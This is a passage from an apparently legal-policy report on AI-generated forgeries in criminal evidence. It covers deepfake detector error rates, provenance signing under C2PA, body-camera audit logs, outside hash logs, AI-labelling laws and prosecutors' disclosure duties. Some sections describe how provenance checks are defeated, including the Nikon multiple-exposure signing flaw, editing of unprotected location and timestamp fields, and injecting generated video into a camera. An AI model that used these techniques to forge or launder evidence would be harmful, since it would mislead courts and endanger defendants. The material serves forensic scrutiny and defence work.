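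### How detectors perform on realistic material

Several deepfake detectors scored about 99% on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with manipulated faces, but such detectors do worse on newer and more realistic deepfakes. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives their accuracy on these as 68% in one place and 80% in another.

The recent test closest to police evidence is harsher. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, ran 18 freely available detectors on 10,000 clips, about 70% of them AI-made. More than half of the source footage came from a collection of crime, disaster, surveillance and war videos. They put every clip through between one and 20 simulated social-media uploads, then measured how many fakes each detector caught when allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine clips. That is a sensible limit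 for a court, since a false alarm could discredit a real victim's video. An ordinary accuracy score hides this risk because it usually counts every kind of mistake equally, as *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) points out.

The best detector caught 14% of the fakes. Sixteen of the 18 caught 4% or fewer, and guessing would have caught 1%.

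Compression explains part of the failure. Before the simulated uploads, the detector that caught 14% scored a fake above a genuine clip 93% of the time. After five uploads, that figure was close to 50%, no better than chance. An examiner with the original body-camera upload therefore has a much better chance of identifying a fake than one with an exported, shortened clip, and the defence usually receives a copy. But the test mostly used generators that anyone can download, and the detector might do worse against stronger commercial models.

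One of the better detectors flagged genuine videos as fake 39 percentage points more often when they showed common camera faults, such as trouble focusing or grain in low light. Body-camera footage of a struggle in a dim shop would probably have several of these faults. Detectors that reason about the content of a scene missed fakes more often when they looked like surveillance, crime or war footage, apparently because real footage of such events is also chaotic and blurred.

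Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found a similar result with nine generators, five of them commercial. The generators continued 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises from the first frame, as the forger does in the recording case. Seven conventional detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests, but averaged between 43.9% and 57.3% on the new clips. Guessing would again score 50%.

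A defence expert could instead pay for a commercial tool, which will generally do better, especially on still images. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested several of them on 232 political images and 173 political videos from social media. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 94% on images and from 45% to 77% on video, and labelling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three video tools. Several companies were advertising accuracy of 98% or more. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the best commercial tools were right on 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings that had circulated in 2024. The audio figure is probably too high, because the people who labelled the recordings had relied partly on commercial detectors.

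Chandra and colleagues also found that freely available video detectors did worse when the fake part was an object or a place. Most such detectors look for fake faces. In the recording case, the suspect's face might be genuine and only the knife fake.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested detection tools on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. The best commercial tool caught 98.7% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 genuine images. Three others flagged no genuine images but caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes. With so few genuine images, the best tool's true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 36%, which is too uncertain for a criminal trial.

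These tests did not concentrate on body-camera footage, which is not simple to test. According to *OmniEye* (2026), a paper on analysing such footage, many jurisdictions do not let agencies send the footage to outside companies' servers. Many commercial detectors run on such servers.

### People, and people with software

Human viewers do little better. Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge whether each of 22 clips was real or fake. Twelve were fake. Participants were right 54.7% of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake, and they called a third of the genuine clips fake. The specialists did no better than the students. They were right only 29% of the time on clips in which software had extended genuine footage, although there were just a few such clips.

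In the study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 68.6% of clips from downloadable generators but 52.9% of those from commercial ones. They recognised only 40.7% of clips from Seedance 2.0 and 45.1% from Kling, two of the commercial generators.

Chandra and colleagues estimated that human analysts could reach at least 90% accuracy, but they based this figure on how often their labellers agreed with one another, which measures consistency more than correctness. Besides looking at the files, the labellers searched for the original source, compared clips with full-length videos and read fact-checkers' reports. This is closer to source examination, and it probably explains most of the analysts' advantage over automated detectors.

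Combining people with software has had mixed results. Tan and colleagues showed their photographs to both people and four general-purpose AI chatbots. The chatbots never called a real photograph fake in 800 judgements, but they caught only 44% of the fakes on average, and 6% of those from the strongest generator. The chatbots' mistakes were largely unrelated to people's, so each might catch fakes that the other missed. Liang and colleagues had less encouraging results. On 633 fakes that had fooled all five of their reviewers, Google's Gemini was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

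Agreement among detection programs is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, because the programs can make the same mistakes. The four chatbots in Tan and colleagues' study tended to miss the same fakes. Scots law requires a second, independent source for the crucial facts in a criminal case, and four detectors trained on similar data would be a poor substitute for that source.

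### Identifying AI-written text

In the statement case, examiners have only words to work with. Text detectors look for wording that is more predictable than most people's, or compare a passage with patterns learned from examples. Early detectors were unreliable. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, in the company's own test, caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. The same year, researchers at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers.

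People who know chatbot prose well can do much better. Jenna Russell, a computer scientist, and two colleagues reported in 2025 that five heavy users of ChatGPT, deciding by majority vote, misjudged only one of 300 articles. Commercial detectors have also improved. But the five readers had whole articles to judge, whereas a witness statement may run to half a page, follow a police template and mix the witness's words with an officer's and a chatbot's. There appear to be no published error rates for police statements.

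Finding that a chatbot wrote the prose would not settle whether the officer fabricated anything, because some forces approve drafting software and an officer may have used a chatbot only to correct the grammar. The court needs to know whether the shopkeeper mentioned a scar. An examiner can look for evidence of this in the interview recording, the emergency call, the officer's notebook, earlier drafts that the word processor saved and any record of the instructions given to the chatbot. The instructions were decisive in *Gibson*, and no detector could have recovered them from the finished statement.

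### What a flag is worth

Suppose that one exhibit in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. A flagged exhibit would then have about a 1.8% chance of being fake, because genuine exhibits so outnumber fakes that most flags would be false alarms. If other evidence had already put the chance of a fake at 1 in 5, the same flag would raise it to about 82%. The table gives the arithmetic for 10,000 exhibits in each case.

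| | Screening every exhibit | Checking exhibits already in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fake before the test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Fakes among 10,000 exhibits | 10 | 2,000 |
| Fakes that the detector flags | 9 | 1,800 |
| Genuine items that it flags | About 500 | 400 |
| Chance that a flagged item is fake | 1.8% | 82% |
| Chance that an unflagged item is fake | 0.01% | 2.6% |

Screening might still help an inspector choose which files to examine closely, since checking 509 flagged files is far less work than checking 10,000. As evidence in court, though, a flag from general screening would be nearly worthless, and about 500 defendants would gain an unfounded reason to call genuine evidence fake. Even a better detector would produce mostly false flags when fakes are rare. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a tool that catches 99%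 of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. If one exhibit in 1,000 is fake, only 9% of that tool's flags would be correct.

A flag could be important for an exhibit already in doubt. The neighbour's doorbell video, which shows the suspect empty-handed, might well justify starting with a 20% or higher suspicion that the exhibit is fake. Updating that figure assumes that the detector's error rates hold for that kind of file, and the recent tests suggest that they often will not. With the best result from Liu and colleagues (14% of fakes caught, 1% of genuine clips flagged), a flag would raise a 20% suspicion to about 78%. A clean result would lower it only to about 18%, so a prosecutor who told the jury that the clip had passed a detector would be giving them almost no evidence that it was genuine.

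Nobody knows what share of police exhibits are fake, and that share may change. Ed Cheng, a law professor whose essay the Committee's papers also reprint, argues that courts need no special rule because juries will trust recordings less as fakes become common. Capra replied that this distrust would apply equally to genuine and fake videos. His reply seems right, because a defendant needs evidence about the particular clip, which the overall rate of fakes cannot provide.

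### When the authority is the suspect

When the police make a recording, they hold the equipment and may also employ the examiner, and courts do not always let the defence inspect the equipment. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a federal case in California, a defendant claimed that wiretap recordings were altered or AI-made and asked to inspect the original capture equipment. The judge refused, reasoning that the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and that the defendant could put his claims to the jury. The defendant may have had no basis for his claim, but he had little chance of finding one without the equipment. Capra called the result less than ideal.

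Police departments can also vouch for their own recordings. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who sued after a scuffle with security staff at a Las Vegas casino said that someone had inserted words he never spoke into the casino's footage and the police body-camera footage. He relied on a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. A police systems administrator declared that the department could not add sound or pictures to its recordings, and the casino's own forensic analyst called its files authentic. The plaintiff had no expert to support his claim, and the judge rejected it after watching the footage. The judge was probably right, but a department that had altered its footage could have filed the same declaration.

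An honest examiner employed by the state may still fail to identify AI-made evidence, because she has to ask colleagues for the logs and a finding of forgery could end their careers. West Virginia's State Police reported no material errors when they audited Zain's files.

The hardest problem is that source examination depends on at least some of the surrounding records being genuine. The examiner checks the file against the camera's log, the upload record and the recordings around it. Some of these are likely to be genuine if one officer forged the clip alone. If the people responsible also control the records, they may have made all of them match the clip, and the examiner would then correctly report no sign of alteration even though the clip is false.

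The best material to compare with police evidence comes from outside the force, such as phone-company records, ambulance logs, shop cameras, passers-by and the company that hosts the video. Cameras that digitally sign each file as they record could also help. Arsenal Consulting's work on Rona Wilson's laptop shows how much an independent examiner can find with a full copy of a disk. An examiner with only printouts of the letters would have found much less.

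### Who can afford an examiner

Most defendants cannot pay for this work. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, US state prosecutors' offices had combined budgets of about $5.8 billion in 2007, and public defender offices spent about $2.3 billion. These figures are old, and the gap per case is smaller than it looks because prosecutors also handle cases in which the defendant can pay a lawyer. But the police and state laboratories do most of the prosecutors' investigation at no charge to them, while about 40% of county-run public defender offices had no investigator of their own.

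A few defenders are better equipped, such as the Legal Aid Society in New York, which has had its own digital forensics unit since 2013. Elsewhere, a lawyer usually has to ask a judge or a funding body to fund each expert, and to explain what the expert is likely to find before anyone has looked. In England and Wales, legal aid pays experts at fixed hourly rates, and lawyers often seek approval in advance. Axios reported in 2025 that there were not enough analysts to check suspected fakes, so a lawyer who gets funding may still have trouble finding someone qualified and willing to work at public rates.

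Courts cannot easily examine suspect evidence themselves. In *Mendones*, Judge Kolakowski remained suspicious of other items the plaintiffs had filed, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them. That was a civil case with a crude fake, and a judge with a full criminal caseload would be even less able to examine a convincing body-camera clip.

### The statement, the clip and the swab

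Examination could expose the scar in the shopkeeper's statement, but a text detector probably would not. If Reed recorded the interview, an examiner or just a careful lawyer could compare the recording with the statement in an hour. If he kept no recording or notes, the defence would need the chatbot's records or the shopkeeper's own memory.

It would be worth running a detector on the original file of the raised-knife clip, mainly because this takes little effort. If the detector flagged the clip, that would support a request for the camera and the server logs, though a judge might want more evidence. A clean result should not reassure anyone. Examining the camera and logs would probably expose an officer who acted alone, but it might find nothing if the whole unit had taken part.

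Testing the suspect file matters least in the laboratory case. There appears to be no published test of software that detects AI-made DNA instrument data. An examiner could look for conflicts with the rest of the instrument's run, but the laboratory holds those records. Retesting what is left of the swab is simpler and gives much stronger evidence, as long as the defence can get it to a different laboratory.

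## Signed recordings and provenance records

Some cameras can digitally sign each recording as they make it, which gives examiners evidence of its origin that they would otherwise have to work out afterward. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that identifies the device or program that made the file and lists later edits. Signatures are very good at exposing changes by people who cannot use the signing key, but the police and their suppliers often control the camera, the key and the storage.

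### How a digital signature works

A camera that signs its recordings uses two linked numbers called keys. The private key stays secret inside the camera, and the public key can be shared. To sign a clip, the camera computes the clip's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a short code, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the clip. If a forger alters one frame, the hash changes and the check fails.

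A small example shows how RSA, a widely used signing method, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7 and the clip's hash is 4. The camera raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A defence expert raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone changes the clip so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and they cannot make a new one without the private key. In this example they could work out the private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys commonly use 617-digit numbers, which nobody is publicly known to have factored.

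The expert must also know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement from a trusted organisation that a public key belongs to a particular camera or company. Web browsers rely on certificates in the same way when they display a small lock beside an address, as heise online's *Photo news* explains. If an unauthorised person obtains the private key, the organisation can revoke the certificate by announcing that nobody should trust it any longer.

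### The C2PA standard

The best-known system for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It calls its records Content Credentials. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, sets out a process that would work roughly like this for a photograph of the robbed shop:

1. The camera takes the photograph, and software inside it writes "assertions" about the file, such as the camera model, the time and the place.
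2. The software computes a hash of the image and adds it to the assertions.
3. It gathers the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with the private key. The assertions, claim and signature form a "manifest", which the software stores with the photograph.
4. An outside timestamp service may add its own signed note of the time.
5. If someone crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that describes the crop, points to the old manifest and carries the program's own signature.
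6. A checking program, called a validator, recomputes the hash, tests the signatures and looks up whether each certificate comes from an approved issuer.

Approved issuers appear on a trust list. C2PA (2025) describes a separate list for timestamp services and a conformance programme that certifies products. In January 2025, the US National Security Agency's *Content Credentials* reported that the specification was on a fast track to become an international standard.

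### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signed bytes have not changed since someone who could use the key signed them. It does not prove that the scene was real or that the recording is complete. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same point about C2PA's assertions, which may have been false from the start even if the signature shows that nobody has changed them.

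A police case from Baltimore shows that a signature can be valid even when the recorded event is staged, as it would have been on this footage. Yu (2019), who runs the US research and advocacy group Upturn, describes how an officer in 2017 left a soup can containing a bag of drugs in a vacant lot, switched on his body camera and pretended to find the drugs. He did not know that the camera also saved the 30 seconds before he pressed the button. Public defenders spotted the planting in that silent footage, a court convicted the officer of fabricating evidence, and prosecutors dropped dozens of cases involving him and two colleagues. Yu points out that a more careful officer could wait 30 seconds after planting the drugs before switching on the camera.

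Genuine footage can also mislead because of the camera's position. In Marion County, Florida, in 2014, body cameras recorded a confused struggle and deputies shouting at a suspect to stop resisting, consistent with a deputy's written report. A fixed camera on a nearby building showed the suspect surrendering while five deputies beat him. Four of the deputies pleaded guilty to federal charges.

C2PA also has trouble delivering the narrower guarantee that a file's bytes are unchanged. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues analysed the specification and tested real products in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). They found that the standard lets a device leave parts of a file outside the signature's protection, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location unprotected. When the researchers changed the location in a signed Pixel photograph,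 a certified validator displayed the false location without warning.

In the shop robbery, the photograph on the dropped phone suggests scouting only because of its time and coordinates. If the phone were a Pixel 10 Pro, an officer could change an innocent photograph's coordinates to the shop's without breaking its signature. Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced timestamps without the validators detecting it, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp.

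Some genuine files fail the check for reasons unrelated to tampering. One unaltered image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later because a certificate had expired. The specification relies on timestamps to keep old signatures checkable indefinitely, but timestamps are optional. Without one, a genuine photograph could fail validation by the time of a criminal appeal, which can come decades after it was taken.

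Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence. They think most of the faults can be fixed and have proposed repairs. Google and the January 2026 version of the specification adopted some of these, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Nikon's camera certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Owners could request a digital certificate online and load it onto the camera. Within about a week Adam Horshack, a member of the photography forum DPReview, found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

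heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the method. Horshack copied a raw image file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6III's memory card. He then used the multiple-exposure function, an ordinary creative feature, to combine the foreign image with a black frame. The camera signed the result as its own photograph. Horshack used the camera to sign an AI-generated image as well, according to Golaszewski and colleagues.

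Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the later email telling customers that Nikon would revoke the certificates it had issued. Revoking them was right, but it did not fully work. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that the validators would have to change too. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025 and report that, months later, Adobe's validator still showed the signature on the forged image as valid. Another validator showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect users' privacy.

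Horshack owned the camera and found a way to feed its signing software a picture from elsewhere, without extracting the private key or breaking any cryptography. A police force also owns its cameras and has far more time to look for such a method. Unlike Horshack, a dishonest force would not publish its discovery.

### How body cameras protect footage

Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, began shipping its Body 3 model in September 2019. *Axon boosts encryption, weighs blockchain to tackle body-cam 'deepfakes'* (Dave, 2019) reported that the camera encrypts its footage and attaches a digital signature to each video. Axon declined to explain how the signature worked, citing its intellectual property. This frustrated researchers who wanted a public standard that anyone could check.

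NYPD's *Evidence Audit Trail* (2023), an exhibit to a New York court's opinion in *People v. Torres*, lists what happened to one Body 3 video. Recording started when the officer pressed the button. After the officer docked the camera, the system uploaded the video and automatically deleted it from the camera. The log then records a checksum (a hash value), an entry reading "Evidence Authenticity Validated" with the camera's serial number, and a second computation of the checksum. The validation entry probably records the server testing the camera's signature. The remaining entries show which officers opened the video, from which network addresses, and what labels they added.

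According to Axon's security document for German customers, not even administrators can edit these logs, and making a shortened clip never changes the original. Axon's staff cannot see a customer's evidence without permission, apart from a small team with emergency access. British forces use the same system, and the National Business Crime Centre (2022), a UK police unit, explains that each force decides which of its staff may view the evidence.

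The system lets users with permission edit a recording's title and identification number. They could also edit its location under the general editing permission until April 2026, when Axon made this a separate permission that is off by default (Axon, 2026). A force also controls how long it keeps footage and the accompanying data. Once the system has finished deleting a file, nobody can recover it.

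Axon's logs could still expose a generated clip. The system accepts video from other makers' equipment, so an officer could presumably upload a file from a computer. That file would receive a hash and a log entry, but it should lack the docking record and the validation entry with a camera's serial number. A second log tracks the camera itself. New York courts' *Device Audit Trail*, another *Torres* exhibit, records even presses of the volume button. If the log for Officer Reed's camera has no button press at the time of the supposed recording, somebody has to explain where the clip came from. Yu also suggests looking for button presses without any footage, which may mean that someone has withheld a recording. The device log carries a warning at the top that it omits "confidential activity", so a defence lawyer should ask what that covers.

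Axis, a rival maker, is more open about its method. Its *Signed video* explains that the camera collects information from successive frames, signs it and stores the signature in the video. Axis publishes the checking software as open source, so a defence expert can examine it. The industry body ONVIF has a similar specification for surveillance cameras, and SDM, a security trade magazine, reports that ONVIF is now working with C2PA.

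### When the police control the system

Signatures will stop many would-be forgers inside the police. An officer who generates a fake video cannot sign it as if it came from Reed's camera, because he doesn't have the private key. He would need a flaw like Nikon's or help from someone with more access. A plain hash doesn't offer this protection, because anyone can compute one for any file.

Signing offers less protection as more of the people running the system take part in the fabrication. An administrator at the police force might grant permissions, delete the genuine recording or replace it with an unsigned substitute. The camera's manufacturer could do more, because it writes the software that decides what the camera signs. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) treats trustworthy administrators as the most important layer of security in a signing service. A private company signing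 its own AI images can reasonably assume its administrators are trustworthy, but a defendant who says the police framed him is disputing that assumption.

Axon has strong reasons not to help anyone forge evidence, since a single proven case could ruin its business. But the police are its customers, and most public information about how its logs resist tampering comes from Axon itself. A court could require an independent technical examination of the system, which would be much cheaper than examining every disputed clip separately.

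One remedy is to lock the private key in hardware. Axis stores each camera's unique key in a tamper-protected component so that even the owner should not be able to copy it. Extracting a key from such a component can take physical access and equipment costing $10,000 to $100,000, according to *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs. That would deter most individual officers, though a police force could afford it.

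Even a well-protected key can sign fake data. *Signing Right Away* (2025) notes that ordinary signing software cannot distinguish pixels from the camera's sensor from those in an injected fake video stream. It proposes using hardware to protect the data all the way from the sensor to the signing chip. A forger could still point the camera at a very good screen, although the sound, the location and the officer's movements would also have to fit the fake scene. *The Birthmark Standard* assumes that the manufacturer is honest and protects the key it uses to approve camera software.

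Another remedy is to give a copy of the footage to a body that the police do not control, such as a court or a public archive. Starling Lab's *Narrative Watch* shows that this is technically feasible. The Stanford-based lab archived body-camera footage and police reports on serious uses of force, with hashes and signatures for checking the files. But it received the files only after police departments had released them, so a department could have altered them first. To prevent this, an outside body would have to receive the footage directly from the camera, and would then hold film of crime victims in their homes and of people who were never charged. It could also come under the influence of the state. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), another proposal for camera authentication, treats control by state-linked or commercial interests as a realistic failure.

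### Sending hashes to an outside log

A public log of hash values avoids most of the privacy problem, because nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would require changing every later one, and outsiders who had kept copies would notice. A blockchain is one way to spread copies of the log among many computers.

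In 2019 the American start-up Amber Video proposed software that would continuously send hashes of footage from police body cameras to a blockchain (Axios, *A certificate of authenticity against deepfakes*, 2019). Josh Mitchell, a security researcher who worked with the company, had already shown that some body cameras could be hacked and their video altered. No camera maker had agreed to install the software at the time. Axon told Reuters the same year that it was researching blockchain, but as of late 2026 no police force appears to publish hashes of its footage on one.

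Suppose Reed's camera did so, hashing each minute of footage separately and sending each hash over the mobile network within seconds. Reed records from 21:31 to 21:52 on 3 March, which produces 21 hashes, and docks the camera at 23:20. The table lists what the log would show after different kinds of tampering.

| Date | What someone does | What the outside log shows | Does it expose the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
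| 3 March | Reed plants the knife before he starts recording | All 21 hashes match | No |
| 3 March | A technician feeds generated video into the camera as it records | All 21 hashes match | No |
| 5 March | A colleague replaces the sixth minute with a generated version and updates the force's own hash | The sixth hash does not match | Yes |
| 9 March | Someone cuts the last three minutes and presents the rest as complete | 21 hashes for 18 minutes of video | Yes |
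| 12 March | Someone deletes the recording and claims that the camera was off | 21 hashes and no video | Yes, but the footage is gone |
| 20 March | Someone generates a clip and attributes it to a second officer's camera | No entry from that camera on 3 March | Yes, if that camera was meant to send hashes |

The log cannot expose the first two acts because it holds the hash of whatever the camera signed first. If that was a fake, the fake will match the logged hash.

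A trusted timestamp forces a forger to make the fake early. By 20 March he may know what the neighbour's doorbell camera recorded and where the suspect's phone was, and he can generate a clip that fits. If the clip has to be timestamped at 21:36 on 3 March, he must make it when he knows almost none of this, so it is much more likely to conflict with evidence that turns up later.

Cameras therefore need to send their hashes to the log quickly. If Reed's camera had no signal and sent nothing until he docked it, a forger with access to the camera would have had 88 minutes after the recording ended, ample time to generate a short clip. The log should also record when a camera was offline, or a force could blame the network for every missing hash. Shortened or blurred copies will not match the logged hashes, so the force must keep the full original.

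### Laws that require marking

Some governments now require companies to label AI output. These laws are mostly meant to prevent public deception, not police forgery, but a label could still expose an officer who forges evidence with AI and forgets to remove it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, providers of generative systems must mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a form that machines can detect. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers them too. Providers need not mark material that was already circulating before August. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that people or organisations using AI to create deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

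The Act's marking and disclosure duties do not apply where the law authorises a use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences. This is sensible, because an undercover officer's false photograph would be useless with an AI label on it. The exception does not authorise anyone to frame a suspect, but it may leave police with lawful access to software that produces unmarked pictures and video, which an officer could misuse. The Act is not law in the United States or in England and Wales, although companies may find it easier to mark their output everywhere.

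California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the Act covers generative services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. These services must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible label, and provide a free public tool for detecting their own marks. Only public authorities can enforce the Act, so a defendant could not sue a company under it for leaving a forged clip unmarked.

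From 1 January 2028, the Act will also cover genuine recordings by requiring makers of new capture devices to offer hidden provenance marks. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for capture-device manufacturers* says these marks must be on by default and give the device's maker and model and the time of recording. The definition of capture device quoted by Mayer Brown (2025) covers video cameras, phones and voice recorders, and seems wide enough to include body cameras. The rule applies to devices first produced for sale from that date, so forces could keep using older cameras for years.

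Defence lawyers should try the free detection tools on any disputed recording. Finding a mark from the company whose software made the clip would be much better evidence than a detector's percentage, though someone could try to discredit a genuine video by running it through an AI editor that adds a mark. Finding no mark means very little, because a forger can use a downloadable model that adds none or a tool whose marks the available checkers do not recognise.

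### Genuine evidence without a signature

Most genuine recordings will lack a usable signature for a long time, because many cameras and phones do not sign their recordings and messaging services often strip attached data from files. WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people film abuses, raised the issue in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, which describes growing pressure for a technical fix to deepfakes. If courts come to expect a signature, they may begin to distrust people who cannot supply one.

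*Semantic Non-Assembly* acknowledges that its system would create this imbalance by offering positive verification only for participating makers' devices. In a criminal case the imbalance would probably favour the state. A police force can buy a thousand signing cameras at once, while the neighbour whose doorbell camera shows the suspect empty-handed may own a cheap model that signs nothing. A strict signature rule would have put recordings like the Marion County surveillance video at a disadvantage.

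Courts should therefore ask who controlled the recording equipment. If a force issues cameras that sign every video and then offers an unsigned clip, its failure to explain the missing signature should count heavily against the clip. A missing signature on a passer-by's video should carry no weight by itself, and the court can examine the device, the file and the other evidence as it does now.

A failed check also needs an explanation before anyone draws a conclusion from it. The Arizona image failed without any tampering, and the validators disagreed about Nikon's image. A valid signature from a police camera deserves some weight, but it should not end the inquiry when the accused has evidence that contradicts what the recording shows.

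### The three cases with signed evidence

In the statement case, an electronic signature on the document would do little, because it would reveal only changes made after signing, and Reed added the scar before the shopkeeper signed. A signed recording of the interview would be far more useful, because Reed could not alter it to include a scar that the shopkeeper never mentioned. Article 50 requires AI text to carry a machine-readable mark, but the mark might not survive when an officer edits the wording and prints it on a police form.

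In the recording case, the generated four seconds should fail the camera's signature check if somebody inserted them after the upload. The force might claim that the clip came from an export or that the validation system had failed. An outside log would make those excuses much harder to defend, since the full original would have to match its entries. If a technician had fed the generated footage into the camera during the recording, the signature and the log would both make the forgery look authentic. The defence would have to rely on other cameras, the scene itself or a witness from inside the unit.

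A DNA instrument could sign its data as a camera can. California's rule for capture devices does not cover such instruments, and C2PA concerns media files, so a laboratory would have to ask the instrument's maker to add signing. Signed data would have made Woods's deletions in Colorado easy to spot, because her edited spreadsheets would not have matched the signed originals. It would also stop an analyst who never ran the test from passing off an AI-generated file as the instrument's output.

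The analyst could get round this by putting a sample taken directly from the suspect into the tube marked as the knife swab. The instrument would measure it correctly and sign the result. Dookhan did something similar when she spiked drug samples.

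## Duties to disclose the use of AI and keep records of it

The Court of Appeal could quote the officer's instructions in *Gibson* because the Copilot conversation had survived. A signing camera would not have helped, because the statement did not come from a camera. For evidence like this, the useful records are the prompts (the instructions a person gives an AI tool), the drafts the tool returns, and the log of who used it. Older disclosure rules cover some of these records, and a few newer laws deal with AI directly.

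### What American prosecutors must already disclose

John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said his companion had done the killing. Prosecutors withheld a statement in which the companion admitted to the killing. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence denies due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

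*Giglio v. United States* (1972) applied the same duty to evidence that damages a prosecution witness's credibility. One prosecutor had promised not to charge the main witness. A second prosecutor, who did not know about the promise, let the witness deny it at trial, and the Court overturned the conviction. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court made prosecutors responsible for disclosing evidence favourable to the defence even when only the police know about it.

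A prompt telling a chatbot to give the robber a scar would clearly come under *Brady* and *Giglio*, because it contradicts the shopkeeper's statement and undermines Officer Reed's credibility. A log showing that Reed had only corrected the spelling would probably not, because it wouldn't help the accused. But a prosecutor who receives a finished statement has little reason to ask whether any prompts exist, and *Brady* does not oblige the police to record them.

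Federal Criminal Rule 16 is wider in one respect, because it covers items that are material to preparing the defence even if they are not favourable to it. But the rule exempts internal reports and memoranda that government agents make while investigating. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that this exemption covers a draft police report and the prompts used to generate it, and no leading decision appears to have settled the point. State courts, which hear most criminal cases, have their own discovery rules, some of which require more disclosure.

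The duty to preserve evidence is much weaker than the duty to disclose it. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a sexually abused boy, which ruined semen stains that might have cleared the accused. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Newer DNA tests cleared Larry Youngblood in 2000, after he had spent years in prison. If a police force routinely deletes every chatbot conversation after 30 days, a defendant would struggle to show bad faith.

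*Generative Suspicion*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, recommends asking for prompt histories, intermediate drafts, edit histories and access logs at the start of a case. If the police cannot produce them, Resch argues, the evidence should be presumed unreliable, and the defence should ask the judge to exclude it or let the jury draw an adverse inference. This proposal seems right as policy, but it goes well beyond what *Youngblood* guarantees. It has a better chance in states whose own constitutions or statutes give defendants more protection.

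### The 1996 Act in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the prosecution's duty to disclose unused material comes from the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996. A code of practice under the Act requires the police to keep relevant material, which is a considerably stronger rule than the one in *Youngblood*. After a conviction, they must normally keep it at least until the prisoner's release.

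The code specifically covers draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. If a chatbot drafts the shopkeeper's statement and she has a paragraph removed, the police should keep the draft. If Reed files the chatbot's text unchanged, the draft is identical to the final version, so this category does not apply. The prompts would still count as relevant material, because they cast doubt on the reliability of the statement.

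In principle, the 1996 duties cover prompts, drafts and logs, but the police decide what is relevant. In a small case the investigating officer may also do the disclosure work, so an officer who wrote a false statement could be responsible for listing the evidence against it.

The UK government has wanted to loosen this system because of the volume of digital material. The Starmer government's announcement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* set out plans to overhaul the 1996 rules and let officers use AI to review and summarise evidence. An average fraud case now contains more than four million documents, according to the announcement. Nobody can read that many, so the plan is reasonable. But the instructions given to the reviewing software would affect what the defence receives, so the police would need to keep them too.

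### Laws on AI-written police reports

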